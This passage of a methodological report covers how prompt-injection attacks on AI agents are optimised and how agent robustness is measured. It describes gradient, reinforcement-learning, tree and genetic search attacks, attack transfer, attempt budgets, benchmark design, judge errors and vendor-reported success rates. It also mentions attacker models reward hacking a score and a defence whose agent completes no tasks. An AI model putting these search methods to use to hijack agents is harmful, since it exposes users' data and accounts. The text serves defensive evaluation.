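1. Propose: write several candidate texts to add to the page.
2. Score: put each candidate into a test copy of the page, run the assistant and grade what it does.
3. Select: keep the most promising candidates.
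4. Update: use the results to change how the next candidates are written, then start again.

The search's success depends heavily on how candidates are scored. If they are graded only as successes or failures, and all of them fail, the attacker can't tell which ones came close, and the search amounts to random guessing.

Partial credit avoids this. In Kurakin and colleagues' test, the attacker's goal is always one specific tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user is booking a tutor. A candidate earns 0.4 if the agent calls the right tool, and up to 0.6 more for the right arguments. If the agent gets two of three arguments right but supplies a wrong number for the third, the candidate scores 0.82. Only scores above 0.99 count as successes, but 0.82 is a sign that the candidate is worth revising.

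A partial score can also mislead, because a candidate may raise it without getting closer to the goal, which is called *reward hacking*. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the goal was to make a model output a certain phrase. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, since models tend to continue a repetition. This earned a high score but did not measure the strength of the defence, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

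Four families of attack use this loop. They differ in the access they need and in what they cost:

| Family | Access needed | Attempts on the target | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods | Weights | About 205,000 per run (Hofer and colleagues) | About 1.5 hours per run on one high-end GPU |
| Reinforcement learning | Text, or output scores for a graded reward | 32 sessions of 5 attempts per case (Nasr and colleagues) | Training an attacker model, which can then write new attacks cheaply |
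| Tree and genetic search | Text | About 250 per case (He and colleagues) to 800 (Nasr and colleagues) | About 0.6 hours per run for tree search, plus the use of two other models |
| Human testers | Text | Varies by person | $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges (Nasr and colleagues) |

### Gradient methods

A gradient method starts with arbitrary tokens around the attacker's instruction and changes them to make a chosen output more likely. Hofer and colleagues write the aim as

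$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} P_\theta\left(y^{*} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})\right).$$

The attacker controls the tokens $x_{\text{adv}}$. The rest of the prompt is $x_{\text{fixed}}$, $C$ combines the two, $y^{*}$ is the output the attacker wants, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.

The best-known version is *Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG). It calculates which replacement tokens look likely to raise the probability of $y^{*}$, tries a batch of them on the model, keeps the best one and repeats. The result is usually gibberish around a readable instruction.

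The calculation is unreliable because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while replacing one token with another is a large jump. Hofer and colleagues tested how much the gradient helps by comparing GCG with a version that picks replacements at random. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and GCG about 25%, so access to the weights gave the attacker no clear advantage in this test.

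Agents add further problems. The exact text of a tool call is long, and one wrong character breaks it, so Hofer and colleagues set $y^{*}$ to a sentence in which the agent agrees to act. But an agent can write that sentence without making the call. The optimised text may also split into different tokens once it is inside a page, which changes what the model reads. Finally, an attacker can't calculate gradients through a tool, as He and colleagues note, so the method doesn't apply directly to a run that alternates between writing and calling tools.

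In Hofer and colleagues' main test on Qwen3-4B, single-task GCG, a gradient method, had an attack success rate of 23.0%. Tree search, which doesn't use the model's weights, reached 44.6%. GCG was especially slow at finding universal attacks, taking 21.9 hours per run compared with 2.4. Gradient methods sometimes work well. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, one reached 96% against a jailbreak defence, but Nasr and colleagues still generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

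### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks. For each of the attacker's goals, the attacker model writes a group of candidate injections, and the target agent runs on each. The reward $r$ is $\Phi_{adv}$ from the last section, so it is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each candidate with the rest of its group:

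$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

$A$ is the candidate's *advantage*, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If one candidate in a group of eight works, $\mu$ is 0.125 and $\sigma$ is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has −0.38. If four work, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. A rare success therefore influences the training more than a common one. But if all eight fail, no candidate scores above the mean and the attacker model learns nothing. This can happen for many groups in a row when the agent is resistant.

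A graded reward gives the attacker model something to learn from before its first success, but a good one is hard to choose. *Learning to Inject* (2026) warns that rewarding an attack for making the target more likely to comply is a weak substitute for rewarding the right tool call, because compliance doesn't guarantee that call. Its attacker model, with only 1.5 billion parameters, still reached an attack success rate of 21.88% against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist injections, on which template attacks failed completely.

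An attacker model that has found one effective strategy earns the same reward for repeating it as for finding another, so it tends to repeat it, a problem called *mode collapse*. Developers have tried adding a bonus for varied text, but He et al. report that attacker models can earn it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words while reusing the same strategy. Such attacks can have a high success rate but reveal only one weakness.

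### Tree and genetic search

Tree and genetic searches use two language models without training either. An *attacker model* rewrites candidate attacks, and a *judge model* grades how close each one brought the agent to the attacker's goal.

*Tree of Attacks with Pruning* (TAP) starts with a few candidate attacks and has the attacker model write several new versions of each. It drops the lowest-graded ones and repeats the process with the rest. A genetic search keeps a larger population of candidates. The version that Nasr and colleagues used groups them by properties such as length and keeps the best in each group, which preserves unusual candidates that might lead to a successful attack later. It then gives the attacker model a selection of past attempts to improve.

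These searches can be quick. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the median successful search took 13 or 14 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B without added defences, and 58 against GPT-5 Mini. The searches usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, well short of the limit of 800. The researchers suspect that running several searches in parallel would help more than making one search longer.

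A search can get stuck when the attacker model keeps producing near copies of its last attempt. To counter this, Chen and colleagues' program for attacking browser agents groups past attempts by strategy and by which part of the goal they missed. It favours groups that have made progress or contain few attempts, and it periodically restarts from the original injection and the best candidates so far.

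The judge model's errors can also misdirect the search. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, the judge identified every attack that worked, but only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successful had worked. The search stops once the grade is high enough, so a mistaken grade can end it too early.

Attacker models sometimes refuse to write attacks. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the attacker, 37% of unsuccessful searches ended with an empty injection. Changing the model's instructions cut this to 2%. In some injections, GPT-5-mini also warned the target that the text was malicious.

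The attacker model's ability makes a large difference. Kurakin and colleagues used a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams, which shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Each agent had 20 attempts per scenario, for a total of 320. When the swarm ran on any of three weaker Gemini Flash models, it never broke Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model, within 150 attempts, so a developer who tested Argon with only those attackers would have reported a perfect score. When the swarm ran on Argon itself, Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 66% after all 320.

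The conditions favoured the attacker, though. The goals were harmless by design, so the models had no reason to refuse them as dangerous, and the researchers had switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. The swarm broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99% of scenarios. Another test kept those defences on and used more harmful goals, a weaker attacker model and a smaller search with 25 queries. That search broke the model in only 6 of 80 scenarios, but too many things had changed at once to tell which of them protected it.

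Stopping a search early can hide a weakness. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) used a genetic search to find attacks that extract secrets from a chatbot's system prompt, trying ten attacks per round. After 25 rounds, none of the five defences that relied on instructions or input checks had suffered what the researchers call a critical leak. In longer runs, all five did, between rounds 39 and 277. Each time, the score stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round. The jumps might well come at different rounds in another run, and Swept AI, the company behind the study, sells this kind of testing. But a flat score at round 25 was poor evidence that these defences would hold.

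### Human testers

People run the same loop by hand, writing a text, watching what the agent does and revising. Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who could follow the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. At least one participant succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that the genetic search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

That comparison is between many people and a single run of a program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Much of the human advantage may therefore come from many people starting afresh with different ideas. Nasr and colleagues also caution that participants varied in skill and put more effort into some scenarios than others. Counting attempts doesn't make the comparison fair either, because a person takes far longer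 over each attempt than a program does.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human testing may now be close to its limit. Attacks from the Gray Swan Arena, a public contest, succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, that figure comes from replaying a fixed set of attacks that people had developed earlier on other models. People who could revise their attacks against the new models might succeed more often.

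### Trying an attack on another model

*Transfer* means finding an attack on one model and using it on another. It would let an attacker practise on an open model, with unlimited attempts that nobody else can see, and then attack a commercial agent once.

Hofer and colleagues tested whether GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B also worked on other models. On Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, the single-task attacks succeeded 24.7% of the time and the universal ones 36.0%. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time. Universal attacks did somewhat better on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 7.7%. Whether the gibberish that GCG produces works on a model seems to depend on the model's family.

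Readable attacks don't necessarily transfer either. The tree search broke Qwen3-4B mostly with text that claimed authority over the agent, a strategy that largely failed on GPT-5. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 fitted in with the user's task.

Models can be vulnerable on the same tasks even when the same attack text doesn't work on all of them. Chen and colleagues ran a separate search for attacks against each of their seven agents. Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant, failed on about 314 of the 1,024 tasks, and all six other agents also failed on 284 of those. So if a strong agent fails on a task, weaker ones probably will too, though the attack may need different wording.

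Attacks can also transfer between tasks on the same model. Kurakin and colleagues ran their swarm on Argon against Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting without any prepared strategies. The target resisted in 35% of scenarios when the swarm began each one from nothing, but in only 5% when the swarm could save the strategies that had worked and reuse them in later scenarios. The swarm could make up to 150 attempts per scenario in both cases, so a limit on attempts per task doesn't account for what an attacker has learned from earlier tasks.

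### How many attempts to allow

Nasr and colleagues argue that testers shouldn't artificially limit an attacker's budget, because the aim is to find out whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Cryptography is secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. By that standard, they say, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours isn't secure.

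The argument for limiting an attacker's queries is that real attackers face limits too. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) discusses a different threat, copying a model by collecting its replies, which also takes many queries. It lists the constraints on the attacker as money, usage quotas, rate limits, monitoring for coordinated activity and enforcement of the provider's terms. These help less when the attacker can get around them. OpenAI, for example, alleges that DeepSeek hid its queries by sending them through third parties.

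Limiting the number of attempts helps most with models that are already hard to break. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, found that a cap could make stronger models significantly more robust but did little for weaker ones. The pattern is similar for prompt injection. Argon's resistance fell by 21 percentage points between 150 and 320 attempts, whereas the resistance of Kimi K3, an open model, was already down to 5% after 150.

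Whether a cap on attempts is realistic depends on who can see them. Nobody else can count the queries an attacker makes to an open model on their own computer. With a commercial assistant, an attacker can practise on their own account, using their own inbox and a copy of the page. The provider may notice the odd traffic, but the shopper has no warning, and one successful page can then work on every visitor. The search may also be short. *PIArena* (2026) tested a search that starts from a prepared list of strategies. The search averaged fewer than two rounds against six of seven defences and 4.6 against the seventh, at about eight seconds per sample. A cap of 150 attempts would do little to limit such an attacker.

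*AgentSecBench* (2026) gives a different reason for a fixed budget: two defences are comparable only if they face the same attack. It therefore uses one prepared attack per task and leaves out attackers who adapt over several turns. But testers can also make the comparison fair by using the same attacker model, starting material and number of attempts against every defence, even though the final attack texts will differ. Kurakin and colleagues do this and report results for budgets of 150 and 320 attempts, so readers can use whichever seems closer to the number a real attacker could make.

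## How an agent's resistance is scored and reported

### What a test case contains

A failed attack shows resistance only if the agent could have done what the attacker wanted and the test would have detected it. Researchers therefore run most tests in simulations, where no real email goes out and a program can check what the agent changed. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024) simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Nasr et al., Hofer et al. and He et al. all ran tests on it.

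Each case has five parts:

- The *environment* is a set of tools and the data they read and write, such as an inbox and a calendar full of invented entries.
- The *user task* is a harmless request, such as counting and summarising the appointments on a certain day.
- The *injection task* is the attacker's goal, such as emailing a security code from the inbox to the attacker.
- The *injection point* is a place in the data that a stranger could plausibly write to and that the agent will read while it does the user task. The attack text goes there.
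- Two *check functions* inspect the data before and after the run. One returns whether the agent completed the user task, and the other whether it met the attacker's goal.

In each environment, the researchers pair every user task with every injection task. The office suite has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 cases, and the four environments together have 629. Hofer and colleagues report that there are now over 900. The cases overlap heavily, because the original 629 contain only 27 attacker goals. An agent that has learned never to email a security code passes all 40 office cases with that goal, so the 629 cases provide less evidence than 629 unrelated ones would.

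The check functions are ordinary code. *ToolEmu*, an earlier benchmark, used one language model to simulate the tools and another to grade the results. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using models this way because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the simulator or the grader.

An agent can also fail the attacker's task because it lacks the ability to do it. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had redirected them. Hofer and colleagues explain that, to detect this, AgentDojo also gives the agent each injection task as a direct request from the user. If the agent can't do the task when its own user asks, its failure to do it for an attacker is little evidence that it resists injection.

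A yes/no check also hides partial harm. One injection task in the travel agency tells the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker, and it succeeds only if the agent does both. The attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-4o, but the agent often did one of the two, so a run could leak the user's details and still count as a successful defence.

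Small changes to the attack text also affect the score. The standard AgentDojo attack presents the injection task as an important message that the agent must deal with first. It worked on GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases when it used no names and in 47.7% when it named both the model and the user correctly. The rate was 23.2% with the wrong user name and 23.7% with the wrong model name. A tester who reuses an attack written for one model against another, without changing the model name, could therefore halve its success rate by accident.

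### Longer tasks and helpful instructions

An agent can do well on AgentDojo by making a plan before it reads any outside text and sticking to it. To pay a named bill, for example, it only has to read the file and send the money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan. The environment also contains few legitimate instructions, so an agent can ignore every instruction it finds there with little loss in performance. On real websites, ignoring them would be a serious handicap, because a checkout page may tell the customer to log in first.

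AgentDyn is a benchmark on which these shortcuts fail. Every task requires replanning, and every task includes at least one outside instruction that the agent has to follow to finish. The tasks are also longer:

| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| User tasks | 97 | 60 |
| Attack cases | 629 | 560 |
| Tools available per task (average) | 19.9 | 33.3 |
| Steps per task (average) | 3.5 | 7.1 |
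| Applications per task (average) | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Li and colleagues also changed where the injections go. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants to invite a woman named Dora to Slack, and the injection sits in the main text of Dora's own website. Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because Dora is innocent and an outsider couldn't edit her page, so they put the injection in an advertising banner instead. That is reasonable for Dora's site but doubtful as a general rule, because an attacker may own the page, as a seller trying to mislead shopping assistants would. Site operators wrote most of the injections in the main web crawl by Khodayari and colleagues.

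A model can score much worse on AgentDyn, the harder benchmark, than on AgentDojo. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, had an attack success rate of 1.9% on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn. It completed about 80% of user tasks under attack on AgentDojo and 53% on AgentDyn. The benchmarks differ in several ways, so these figures don't show which difference made the attacks more effective.

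AgentDyn tests the usefulness of defences better than it tests their security. Its default attack is the same "important message" template, and Li and colleagues concede that their attacks are relatively weak against the latest models, many of which were probably trained on that template. They also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents otherwise kept asking. Without that instruction, some attacks might have failed because the user could have refused.

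How precisely the user words a request may also matter, because an injection can more easily pass as part of a vague task. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that can run on AgentDyn's 60 user tasks, sorts them into 12 that leave the action open, 30 that leave some of its parameters open and 18 that specify everything. OpenAI advises users to give agents specific tasks and to avoid broad instructions, such as to review their emails and take whatever action is needed.

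### Utility, and the agent that refuses everything

An agent that refuses every request has an ASR of 0%, but it also completes none of the user's tasks. Researchers therefore report two figures alongside the ASR. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack, and *utility under attack* is the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the user's task.

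Something close to this happened on AgentDyn. The table gives results from Li and colleagues for five agents:

| Agent | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 55.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o with PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o with CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL is a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data. It has a perfect ASR here because the agent never completed anything. CaMeL kept its utility high on AgentDojo, so this result doesn't mean it is useless in general. *AutoDojo* leaves CaMeL out of its own test on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs security policies written for each set of tasks.

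Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B have the same attack success rate (ASR), but Claude completed six times as many user tasks. Llama's rate could reflect resistance, an inability to use 30 tools, or both, and the ASR alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The results for PromptGuard 2, an injection detector, show why a test should measure utility both with and without attacks. This setup discards a tool's whole output whenever the detector finds an injection in it. Benign utility was 60%, so a test without attacks would not have revealed a problem. Under attack, utility fell to 20.8% because the agent lost information it needed along with the injection.

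GPT-4o's utility under attack is 2 percentage points higher than its benign utility. That gap is well within chance because, with only 60 user tasks, the benign figure has a standard error of about 6 points.

The three figures together still don't show what matters most to the user, which is how often the agent finishes the task and the attack fails. GPT-4o completed the user's task in 55.5% of attacked cases, and the attacker succeeded in 37.8%. The share of good outcomes could therefore be anywhere from 17.7%, if the agent also finished the user's task every time the attacker succeeded, to 55.5%, if it never did. Papers also define utility under attack differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a completed user task only if there are no harmful side effects, while He and colleagues count any completed user task, including one in a run that leaked the order confirmation. Researchers have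 the result of both checks for every run, so they could easily report the share of good outcomes directly.

### Success over repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time. If every attempt has an independent 2% chance, the probability that at least one of 50 attempts works is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

But a 2% average can also come from a few weak cases. If the attack always works in 2% of cases and never in the others, 50 attempts break the same 2% of cases that one attempt does. More generally, if the attack works with probability $p_i$ in case $i$, and attempts on the same case are independent, the share of $n$ cases broken within $k$ attempts is

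$$\text{ASR}(k) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k.$$

In the following made-up examples, a single attempt always has a 2% success rate:

| Where the attack works | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every case, 2% of the time | 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% |
| In one case in 10, 20% of the time | 2% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| In one case in 50, every time | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A single-attempt score doesn't show which row describes a real agent, so testers have to repeat the attack, but many tests don't. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, runs its 13 models at temperature zero. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but repeating the same attack then reveals little about how often it would succeed with normal sampling.

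Published results for repeated attempts mostly fall between the extremes. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with attacks that The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes as very strong. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the results of a later Gray Swan benchmark that covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. The fourth column shows what the results would have been if the attempts were independent.

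| Model | One attempt | Attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

Every measured figure is below the one calculated by assuming that attempts are independent, as expected if some cases are much harder to break than others. More than a third of the Opus 4.5 cases apparently withstood 100 attempts. Extrapolating from the single-attempt score of 4.7% under that assumption would have made the model look almost defenceless, while quoting the score alone would have made it look fairly safe.

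When an attacker learns from failures, as the search in *BrowseSafe++* did, the chance of success within $k$ attempts can be higher than the figure calculated by assuming the attempts are independent. The result for $k$ attempts therefore depends on whether the attacker repeats the same attack, tries different attacks from a list, or revises earlier ones.

### What a score of zero proves

A test in which no attack works doesn't show that none can. If an attack worked 3% of the time, it would still fail 100 times in a row with a probability of about 5%. Statisticians turn this around to get an upper limit. After $n$ independent trials without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is

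$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an attack never succeeds in testing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3% after 100 trials and about 0.3% after 1,000. To support a claim that an attack works less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 trials with no successes.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones an attacker might use, up to about 2.3% of the full set could still be breakable. The result is very good by the previous year's standards, but if a million shopping agents visited an attacker's page, even a success rate far below 2.3% could mean many successful attacks.

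The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. A hundred attempts on each of ten scenarios makes 1,000 trials, but if the scenario largely determines whether an attack works, those trials provide little more information than ten would. The bound is then closer to 26% than to 0.3%.

The bound also applies only to attacks from the same source as the ones tested. This is the more serious limit, because running more trials does not remove it. In the Google DeepMind swarm study, the weaker attacker models never broke Gemini 4 Argon, but Argon did when it was used as the attacker. Repeating the test a hundred times with the weaker models would have tightened the bound for them, but that bound would still have been wrong for attacks by Argon.

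### Mistakes in judging success

Code can check whether an agent sent an email to a certain address. It is harder to write code that checks whether a summary was misleading or whether an agent leaked part of a secret in other words, so many testers use a language model as the judge. A judge can miss attacks that worked (false negatives) and report success for attacks that failed (false positives). If $p$ is the true ASR, $s$ the share of real successes that the judge catches and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes, the reported rate is

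$$sp + f(1-p).$$

False positives distort the reported attack success rate (ASR) most when attacks rarely work. Suppose the true ASR is 1%, and the judge catches 95% of successes but counts 2% of failures as successes. The reported ASR is then 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the reported successes are actually failures. At a true ASR of 50%, the same judge would report 48.5%, which is close enough for most purposes.

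Real judges can be much worse than this. In the tree search by Hofer and colleagues, nearly half of the attacks that the judge marked as successful had failed. Using the judge's verdicts as the final score, instead of AgentDojo's check functions, would have nearly doubled the reported ASR on those attacks.

A tester who knows $s$ and $f$ can solve the formula for $p$, but measuring $f$ precisely enough takes a lot of work. If people read 100 failed runs and find that the judge was right about all of them, $f$ could still be as high as 3%, which is more than the whole ASR of a resistant agent. When the judge flags few successes, it is more practical to read all of them, as Nasr and colleagues did. This removes false positives but not false negatives, because nobody rereads the runs that the judge called failures. A tester can estimate the false negatives by reading a random sample of those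 runs.

Scoring code also makes mistakes, usually because its checks are too literal. The hotel task counted as a failure when the agent had done half of it. A function that checks only for sent emails would miss an agent that put the stolen data in a web address and opened it.

### What the developers report

Developers publish most of their test results in *system cards*, long documents that accompany new models. One Anthropic card has separate sections for red-teaming by outsiders, a live bug bounty, and adaptive attackers on three *surfaces*, the kinds of product in which the model reads injected text. These surfaces are coding tools, control of a whole computer, and the browser.

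An agent's resistance can depend more on the surface it runs on than on the model. In a restricted coding environment, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate over 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. On the graphical interface, the success rate reached the 78.6% shown in the table above. Both figures come from the same February 2026 card, so Opus 4.6's resistance can't be reported as a single figure without naming the surface.

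Developers also add *safeguards*, which are defences outside the model. OpenAI lists monitoring that scans for and blocks injections, checks on links, sandboxes that limit what an agent can reach, and requests for confirmation before important actions. Testing the model alone measures the effect of its training, but users are exposed to the attacks that get past both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic reports some results with and without safeguards. In the table, the Opus 4.5 figures come from Anthropic and the rest come from VentureBeat, which covered Opus 4.8 in a later article.

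| Model and surface | What the figure counts | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Share of attacks that worked | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | Success on a single attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |

Safeguards cut the attack success rate by more than 80% in the browser, by 70% in coding and by only about 25% on the graphical interface. The graphical interface figure is measured after 200 attempts, and a safeguard that stops most attempts can still fail once in a long series. The three rows also differ in model, surface and attacker, so they don't show that browsers are safest.

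Anthropic's 1.4% is the share of attacks that worked, not the share of test environments that the attacker broke. Its adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. If every environment faced 100 attacks, a 1.4% rate means an average of 1.4 successes per environment. All the successes could have come from a couple of very weak environments, or the attacker could have broken nearly every environment at least once. The difference matters when an attacker needs only one success.

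With the same safeguards, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9%, which is 0.5 points worse than Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 ranks ahead in Anthropic's chart. Each figure comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.35 points, even if all the attempts were independent. The safeguards clearly helped both models, but the difference is too small to establish which was more resistant with them on. Without them, the gap was much larger (8.0% against 13.8%).

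The Gray Swan benchmark is the best basis for comparing developers because it reports the same measure for many models, which is how often attacks succeed within 15 attempts. The Opus 4.8 figure is from The Decoder, and the others are from Schneier on Security.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
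| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The gaps between developers are large. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Small gaps, such as the one between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, deserve much less weight. The results may also be biased in favour of Anthropic, which uses a Gray Swan tool called Shade to attack its own models and may have had more practice against this style of attack than its competitors.

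Opus 4.5's score of 1.4% in late 2025 and Opus 5's score of 2.0% in July 2026 don't show that Anthropic's models got worse, because the two figures aren't comparable. The first counts individual attacks on a browser with safeguards, while the second counts success within 15 attempts on a different benchmark. On a measure that covers both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the rate fell by nearly two-thirds. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in its resistance to injection in coding, computer use and browser use. Opus 4.5's earlier result of 33.6% after ten attempts comes from a Gray Swan test, as does the 2.0%, but the attacks may have been different, so comparing the two could overstate the progress.

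OpenAI is less specific about its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't help compare the two companies, because a model could be significantly more robust than Sol and still be well behind Opus 5.

Google's most informative number comes from the swarm study, in which attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 34% of scenarios after 320 attempts. This is much higher than Opus 5's 2.0%, but the attacker had more than 20 times as many attempts and other advantages described in the last section. Nobody knows which model is more resistant, because they haven't been tested against the same attacker.

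Scores like these also go out of date quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that by the third week of that month, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2, and Google had added three models to its Gemini 4 line. A company that builds on one of these models can't rely on the previous version's score.

### Competitions and government tests

Developers choose which of their own results to publish, so tests by outsiders are valuable even when they are less tidy. Nasr and colleagues organised a contest in which human attackers succeeded in every scenario. A report based only on the fixed attacks that the researchers used for comparison would have given the agents a perfect score, because none of those attacks succeeded.

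Contest results are good evidence that a weakness exists but poor evidence of how common it is. Participants found 265 successful attacks against the Spotlighting defence and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. People may have attacked Spotlighting more often or copied one good idea many times, so these counts don't show that it is weaker. Nasr and colleagues warn that their robustness figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences. To rank defences, organisers would have to record failed attempts as well as successes and get the same people to spend similar effort on each defence.

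In January 2025, the US government agency NIST published the results of an exercise on *agent hijacking*, its name for indirect injections that take over an agent. Adaptive and repeated attacks did better than fixed attacks tried once, according to a timeline by the security company Penligent. At least one developer, Anthropic, later moved toward reporting adaptive and repeated attacks. In November 2025 it described a browser attacker that got 100 attempts per environment, and three months later its Opus 4.6 card broke results down by surface, number of attempts and safeguards. It is unclear whether the NIST exercise prompted any of this, and academic benchmarks were already moving toward adaptive attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues had designed AgentDojo in 2024 so that others could add such attacks, arguing that it is extremely easy to build a defence against any particular attack.

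### What a robustness claim must state

"Our agent blocks 99% of prompt injections" could describe almost any of the agents above, including some that an attacker would break within an afternoon. To be worth relying on, such a claim has to state:

- The exact model, the product or surface, the tools the agent had, and which safeguards were on. If the agent could ask for confirmation, the claim should also state how the simulated user replied.
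- Where the injected text appeared, and why a real attacker could have written there.
- Who or what produced the attacks, which model they were developed on, and whether the attacker knew the defence and could revise after failures.
- The number of attempts per case, with results for several budgets, and whether the attacker could carry lessons from one case to the next.
- Whether the ASR is a share of attacks or a share of cases, how many of each there were, and a confidence interval. For a score of zero, this means the upper bound.
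- Benign utility with and without the defence, utility under attack, and the share of attacked cases in which the agent finished the user's task and the attacker got nothing.
- How often the agent completes the attacker's task when its own user asks for it.
- What counted as a success, how the test treated partial successes, and the judge's error rates on runs that people had checked by hand.

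## How published defences fared against adaptive attackers

Published defences against prompt injection often score almost perfectly on fixed attack sets. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, tested how well twelve defences, some of them against jailbreaks, resist attackers who adapt to them. They attacked each defence with the search method they thought most likely to beat it. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

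Three of the twelve defences retrain the model on attacks. The other nine leave the model unchanged and add safeguards outside it, such as extra text in the prompt, a separate detector or a hidden check. The researchers tested seven of these nine on AgentDojo, using the benchmark's standard "important message" attack and a genetic search of up to 800 queries per case. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, except for the last column, which shows the search's success on GPT-5 Mini.

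| Defence | Benign utility | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search | ASR, search on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
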